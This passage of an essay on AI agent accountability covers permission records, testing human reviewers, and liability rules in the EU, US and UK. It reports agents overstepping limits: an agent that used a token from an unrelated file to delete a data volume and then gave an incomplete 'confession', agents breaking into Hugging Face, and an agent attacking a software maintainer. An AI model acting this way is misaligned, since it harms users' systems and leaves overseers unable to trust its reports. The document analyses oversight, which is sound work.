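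Nothing suggests that anyone at PocketOS or Railway wanted deniability. But Crane could truthfully say that he hadn't known what the token allowed, because he had never written down its purpose and its actual powers were recorded only in Railway's system. A permission record would have listed the token's purpose, "manage web addresses", next to its power to "delete any volume in the account", so anyone could have seen the mismatch. An insurer can likewise compare what its policies allow an agent to do with what the agent's credentials allow every month.

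South and colleagues would start with the credentials. They consider plain-language rules too imprecise to enforce on their own, since people may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They suggest having a language model translate the rules into exact permissions for a person to check, though they admit that the person may miss translation errors. The best evidence for enforcing limits comes from system tests by Hossain and colleagues. For one agent, the share of attacks that caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% when their monitor blocked actions instead of only reporting them.

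### Testing whether a reviewer can refuse

An insurer that can say "a qualified nurse approved every denial" has a strong defense, unless someone has measured how reliably she catches errors. The most direct way to measure this is to insert known errors into the cases she reviews and count how many she catches.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers use the company's programming tool, which asked for permission before running commands. At one point, the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

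People may do better in their real work than these figures suggest, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing human approval with the automated checker, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. But other evidence also points to tired reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape constant prompts.

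People seem to use more judgment when asked about bigger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. A user may reject a plan just because they wanted something else, so the two figures don't measure the same skill. Still, they suggest an insurer would get more judgment from asking an executive once about a goal than from asking a nurse 200 times a day about its results.

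The insurer could test its nurses by adding 50 wrongful denials a month to their files, all from old claims so that no patient is affected. If the nurses catch seven, the catch rate is 14%. To find out why the rate is so low, the insurer could give some nurses ten minutes for each file, others the full medical record, and others both. If only those with the full record improve, the nurses lacked information more than time.

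Power is harder to test because it depends on what happens after the nurse refuses. The insurer would have to count how many real refusals a supervisor reversed and check whether nurses who refused often got worse evaluations. Even a nurse who spots every error lacks the authority described in her job description if she loses her bonus for reporting them.

Managers can spoil these tests by using obvious errors or warning the staff. They can also hold a low score against the nurse, even though it may only reflect her working conditions. Reporting results without names, grouped by caseload and by the information available, would make it harder to blame individual nurses. The insurer could also replace its nurses with an automated checker, which might catch more mistakes. Somebody would then have to answer for the checker's error rate, or the same gap in accountability would remain.

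### What a good record leaves unsolved

Even a perfect log is useless if nobody reads it, as happened with the insurer's 4,000 doubtful denials. Somebody has to be responsible for reading it and has to receive the alerts. Recording who received each alert and when they opened it would at least make it harder to claim that the warning never arrived.

Detailed logs also invade people's privacy. The sample entry contains a patient's medical history and times a nurse's work to the second, which a manager could use to make her work faster. In the system South and colleagues describe, the company that verifies identities could follow an agent's activity across many services. Chan and colleagues warn in their paper on infrastructure that tying every agent to a legal identity could discourage whistleblowers, so they don't recommend it for every use. Anonymity is much harder to justify for a claims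 agent that affects people's medical care than for an agent that helps an employee contact a journalist.

An agent's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. When Crane asked why the agent had deleted the volume, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the principles it had violated. As Crane quotes it, the confession did not mention that the agent had taken a token from an unrelated file, which was the most important fact about how the deletion became possible. Crane knew about the token from other evidence. The approval screens that Hossain and colleagues built therefore rely only on recorded events, not on the agent's account. The insurer could keep its agent's explanations but test them. If the agent gives the missing record as its reason, the insurer can add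 the record, rerun the claim and see whether the decision changes.

Certificates can mislead as well. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. An insurer with the wrong incentives might likewise advertise its decisions as "fully logged and human-reviewed".

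Finally, naming an owner for every agent can create a new scapegoat. The insurer could appoint a head of AI accountability, put her name on every log entry and give her no say over the 8% goal. Mao and colleagues argue that accountability has to rest with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the results. An outsider can check her control by asking whether she has ever stopped an agent and who can order her to restart it. The log should also record what she asked for and didn't get. If the finance director rejected her request for a monthly check of a hundred denials, the entry should name them both.

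## Legal duties that remove the reward for ignorance

A finance director who refuses to pay for a monthly check of a hundred denied claims may save the insurer money. In many areas of law, a company owes much more for a harm it knew about than for one it didn't, so finding a problem can cost it more than never looking. Lawmakers can change this in several ways, and a simple calculation helps compare them.

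### When it pays not to test

Suppose a company uses an AI tool that has a 30% chance of having an unlawful flaw. If the flaw exists and nobody fixes it, the company will have to pay $10 million if it knew about the flaw and $2 million if it did not. A test costs $0.2 million, and a complete fix costs $3 million.

- Not testing costs 0.3 × 2 = $0.6 million on average.
- Testing costs 0.2 + 0.3 × 3 = $1.1 million on average, because the company pays for the fix whenever it finds a flaw.

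The company therefore saves half a million dollars by not testing. If liability were $10 million either way, not testing would cost 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million and testing would still cost $1.1 million, so the company would test.

Courts can also change the result by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If they do this with probability *d*, the average cost of not testing, in millions of dollars, is

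$$0.3\,[10d + 2(1-d)] = 0.6 + 2.4d$$

Testing becomes the cheaper option once *d* exceeds about 21%. But *d* could be close to zero here, because the US test for willful blindness requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. A company that sees a 30% chance of a flaw may not meet that test.

These results assume that the test is always right, the fix removes all liability, and every unfixed flaw leads to a payment. They also assume that the company cares only about its average cost and cannot drop the tool. The numbers are invented, so they can illustrate how a rule changes the incentive but not how often real companies avoid testing.

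In this example, a company that tests never pays the $10 million penalty for knowing, because fixing the flaw is cheaper. That penalty makes the company fix what it finds, but whether it tests depends on the penalty for not knowing. Testing becomes the cheaper choice once that second penalty exceeds about $3.7 million. Charging $2 million whether or not the company knew would make things worse, because a company that found a flaw would rather pay the $2 million than spend $3 million on a fix.

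The assumption that every flaw leads to a payment matters most. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated denials. If victims recovered 5% of a $10 million liability, not testing would cost the company an average of $150,000, and testing would not be worthwhile even under a rule that held the company liable regardless of what it knew.

### How the rules compare

The table applies the same figures to several legal rules.

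| Rule | What a company that did not test pays for a flawed tool | When testing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Liability depends on knowledge | $2 million | Never |
| Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge | $10 million if a court finds it, otherwise $2 million | The chance of that finding is above 21% |
| Negligence | $10 million if victims prove carelessness, otherwise nothing | The chance of proof is above 37% |
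| Strict or vicarious liability | $10 million if victims bring a successful claim | The chance of a successful claim is above 37% |
| Duty to test, added to the first rule | $2 million, plus a fine it risks even if the tool has no flaw | The average fine is above $0.5 million |
| Failure to prevent | $10 million if a court convicts it | The chance of conviction is above 37% |

Under negligence, a court asks whether a careful company would have tested. If victims lose $10 million whenever the tool is flawed, testing and fixing cost $1.1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm, so skipping the test is careless. But the victims have to prove the carelessness, and the company holds most of the evidence.

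*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main rule for developers of the most capable models. Ramakrishnan would ease the burden of proof in the clearest cases, where a model does something closely resembling a serious human wrong, such as theft, by letting a jury infer carelessness from the behavior alone. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead defended their own conduct, claiming to have taken reasonable precautions.

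Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it knew of a danger, but what it knew can still affect how much it pays. Ramakrishnan calls strict liability a partial cure at most, because juries can award punitive damages against a company that knew. Suppose a company pays $10 million for an unfixed flaw, and another $10 million if it knew about the flaw. If fixes sometimes fail, a company that tests risks paying $20 million, while one that doesn't test risks $10 million. Testing then saves the company money only if fixes fail less than about 32% of the time, compared with 63% without punitive damages. Lawmakers could abolish punitive damages, but then a company that knowingly left patients at risk would pay no more than an unlucky one.

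Respondeat superior is a form of vicarious liability that makes companies answer for their employees. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would apply that rule to AI agents, which have no money of their own. She would treat whoever is best able to monitor and guide the agent as its principal, and if there were several principals, she would let victims recover the full amount from any one of them. The insurer and its vendor could argue about their shares of the payment after the patient had received her money.

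Employers can usually escape this liability when an employee is on a "frolic", the legal term for a personal errand. Lior wrote that AI agents have no frolics because they exist only to carry out assigned tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face make this harder to believe, but her rule would still work if courts also held the principal liable when an agent strays from its task. A principal is vicariously liable only if its agent did something wrongful, so courts would also have to decide what counts as wrongful when software does it.

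A duty to test applies even to companies whose victims never sue. If a regulator inspects one company in ten, a fine of just over $5 million for failing to test removes the half-million-dollar advantage of ignorance. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of other dangerous products often test because a regulator may punish them for not testing. He concludes that AI developers also need outside supervision before harm occurs, since lawsuits alone can discourage them from investigating.

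Legal presumptions make negligence easier to prove. Suppose victims have a 20% chance of proving carelessness, so that not testing costs a company $0.6 million on average. If a company without test records had to prove that it was careful, and the victims' chance of winning rose to 60%, the average cost would rise to $1.8 million. However, a presumption against companies that *withhold* records may not apply to a company that never made any.

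### Failing to prevent fraud

British law already gives companies a reason to look for fraud. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization commits an offense if an employee, agent or other person performing services for it commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. The offense took effect on September 1, 2025. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew of the fraud.

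The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. According to the UK government's guidance, it will rarely be reasonable to have done no risk assessment at all. A company that looked for fraud risks and missed one is therefore in a better position than one that never looked, which reverses the incentive in the original calculation.

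Suppose a sales manager at a British insurer uses an AI agent to send customers false descriptions of their cover. The manager has committed fraud, and the insurer must show what it did to prevent this. But if nobody intended the agent to lie, the offense of failing to prevent fraud probably does not apply, because it requires a *person* to have committed fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty. The same gap protects AI companies from US hacking charges.

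Parliament could close this gap by requiring companies to prevent AI conduct that would be fraud if a person had done it. Courts would then need a way to tell whether an agent had been dishonest or merely wrong. They could still allow a company a defense if it had tested the agent properly.

### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU AI Act imposes several duties that would make it harder to stay ignorant, but the main ones do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

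*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article specifies what a log must contain, including who verified a result, only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. An insurer could comply with a rule like this without recording who set the 8% goal or how long the nurse spent on each file. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs miss many failures because those failures arise from how people delegate and oversee the work.

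Under the human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focuses too much on the developer and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A developer's warning about automation bias would not give the nurse more than two minutes for each file, because only the insurer can change that limit.

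According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use. If they have reason to consider that the system may present a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the authorities. Because this duty doesn't require certainty, a company gains less by avoiding confirmation. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This is longer than the 30 days in the earlier example, but the logs may still be gone if a patient sues after a year.

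These duties would not necessarily cover the insurer's agent even in Europe. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims. Systems in use before the new dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring company therefore has some reason to launch its screening tool before December 2027 and avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it safer.

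### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is much closer to taking effect. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless or knew of the defect.

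The directive gives a claimant several ways around missing evidence:

- Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or caused the damage through an obvious malfunction.
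- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A company that never tested its product has not refused to disclose test results, because it has none and the directive does not require it to run a test for the claimant. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove can still help the claimant, and the duties in the AI Act may also help once they apply. If a court treated Article 12 of that act as a mandatory safety rule of the relevant kind, it could presume that a product without the required logs is defective.

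Manufacturers have a defense if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. A company cannot rely on this defense by saying that its own staff never looked. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will not allow the defense. The law firm also notes that messages with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. A European claimant might therefore obtain documents like the bias tests that Workday kept secret, depending on who ran the tests and where.

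The directive also makes it harder for companies to avoid responsibility through contracts and long supply chains. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and several companies that caused the same damage can each owe the full amount. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one or its own supplier within a month. These rules would not have helped the software maintainer attacked by an OpenClaw agent, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

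The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. Its largest gap is financial loss. A patient whose illness worsened after a wrongful denial might have a claim, if the court accepted that the software was defective and had caused the injury. But if she had paid for the treatment herself and recovered, she would have no claim under the directive. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover those losses.

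Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts and five had made no known progress. Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that might make the presumption for difficult cases easier to use. This could lead to disputes because the directive is supposed to set the same level of protection in every member state.

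A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as calls for new rules grow. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

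### Reports, whistleblowers and audits in US states

Three US states have laws aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

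A duty to report can make ignorance more attractive if it applies only after a company discovers a problem. If reporting a flaw costs the company in the example $1 million in bad publicity and extra scrutiny, the average cost of testing rises from $1.1 million to $1.4 million, while the cost of not testing stays at $0.6 million. Reports still help regulators and other companies learn from accidents, so it is better to keep the duty to report and add a duty to look for problems.

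Audits help because the auditor's job is to look for problems, but an auditor who sees only the documents a company selects may know as little as the insurer's nurse. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who heard a manager cancel a test tell a regulator why it was cancelled, which raises the chance that a court will treat the company's ignorance as deliberate.

These laws would not help the insurer's patients, because the insurer does not develop frontier models and wrongful denials are not the kind of catastrophe the laws address. They are more relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. As Ramakrishnan notes, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", and New York's law covers autonomous conduct that would be a crime. Both states therefore require developers to plan for harmful acts that no person intended.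 But California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

A company can treat fines as an expense, so some lawmakers have tried to make individual managers responsible as well. After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". In response, the UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, including insurers.

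A firm must get a regulator's approval before someone takes a senior management role. The firm writes a statement of what that person is responsible for, and larger firms also map how their managers' responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager was responsible for, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager didn't know about the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this in 2016, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

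If the insurer were British, the map would have to show who was responsible for claims and who for technology. Neither could easily say that checking the agent was nobody's job. They could still argue about what was reasonable, but a head of claims who had never asked for an error rate would have a weak case.

Regulators have issued few public fines under the regime. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine showed that they could punish a chief executive, but Staley had acted personally, so they did not have to trace a failure through layers of staff.

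The case of the British bank TSB is more relevant to delegation. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by SABIS, a company in the same banking group. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023, one of them fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly, which included getting enough assurance that SABIS was ready.

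Abarca was a senior executive with formal responsibility for the technology, and he could have asked for better evidence, so he was not a scapegoat in the way the nurse would be. But TSB's board had approved the move, and regulators announced no fines against the chief executive or other directors. Under the regime, they penalised someone with real control over the supplier, though perhaps not everyone who had shaped the decision. Abarca's fine was also small compared with the bank's.

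In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, nearly all the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior, but they were answering their own regulator, so this is weak evidence. The regime may mainly affect managers who never face an investigation but keep better records in case they do. Some of those records will reflect real checks, but others will exist mainly to protect the manager.

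A firm could still use the map to create a scapegoat, like the head of AI accountability who has no say over the savings goal. Regulatory approval makes this harder, because the regulator can ask whether the person has enough authority. It would be harder still if whoever set a goal for an AI system automatically became responsible for checking its effects.

### Useful AI, small companies and paperwork

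One of Ramakrishnan's arguments against broad strict liability is that heavy liability could discourage AI that does more good than harm. A developer that releases a tool for finding security flaws may help thousands of organizations defend themselves, but it receives only part of that benefit. If it had to pay for every attack the tool enabled, it might keep the tool private even when releasing it would be better for the public. Under negligence, a court can take the tool's benefits into account.

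This argument is much weaker for the insurer, which keeps most of the savings from its agent and can see whom the agent harms. Making the insurer pay for wrongful denials would mainly discourage those denials. A Green member of the European Parliament made a similar point in the debate Stanciuc describes: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

Small companies have a better complaint, because a test may cost them as much as it costs a large one. Suppose a company's liability and repair costs are one-twentieth of those in the example, but the test still costs $0.2 million. Even if the company were liable regardless of what it knew, not testing would cost $0.15 million on average, and testing $0.245 million. On these figures, testing isn't worthwhile for companies less than about a tenth the size of the one in the example.

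It would usually make more sense for the vendor to test once and share the results with all its small customers. Each customer would still have to check whatever depends on its own circumstances, such as which records the agent receives. Company size is also a poor guide to harm, since a small company can use AI to make decisions about many people. A rule could exempt a five-person bakery that uses AI to plan its shifts without exempting a five-person company that screens a million tenants.

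Companies may also comply only on paper. The professional association IAPP warns that teams often point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is by name, what they have authority to decide, when they must intervene and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A company can fake much of this too. Evidence of results, such as how many planted errors a reviewer caught, is harder to fake, but a regulator needs skilled staff to check how the company got the number. Even false paperwork has some value, because a signed false statement can be easier to prosecute than silence.

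### Companies that cannot pay, and companies with insurance

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent harms so large that they would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three levels of safety. Under strict liability, it can lose at most its $5 billion, so its average costs at each level are as follows.

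| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Average cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The developer would choose the basic program, although the comprehensive one would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid liability altogether. If courts require the advanced program, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $50 million with no liability, compared with $60 million for the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer still saves $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. For harms on this scale, a regulator would have to require the safety program before the model's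 release.

Smaller companies can run out of money paying for much smaller harms. Lawmakers could require them to hold enough funds or insurance to pay likely claims. Insurance protects victims but can remove a company's reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a policy covers the whole $10 million and costs the same whether or not the company tests, the company saves nothing by testing, even under strict liability.

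Insurers can restore the incentive to test through discounts and deductibles. In the original example, testing and repairing the tool eliminates an average loss of $3 million, so an insurer could offer a discount well above the $1.1 million average cost of that work. It could also set a deductible of $4 million, just above the $3.7 million at which testing becomes worthwhile. Lior expects insurers to encourage caution in these ways as they gather data, though she acknowledges the risk of moral hazard. For now, insurers have little experience of how often AI agents fail.

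Many companies may have less insurance cover than they think. Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, finds that ordinary business policies typically do not cover mental and emotional harm from algorithms, and often exclude intentional misconduct. She argues for specialized policies to fill these gaps. Liability policies commonly exclude problems the customer knew about before buying. If the specialized policies did the same, a company could lose its cover by finding a flaw but keep it by never testing, which would again reward ignorance. An insurer can avoid this by requiring a test before it sells the policy and covering whatever the test could not have found.
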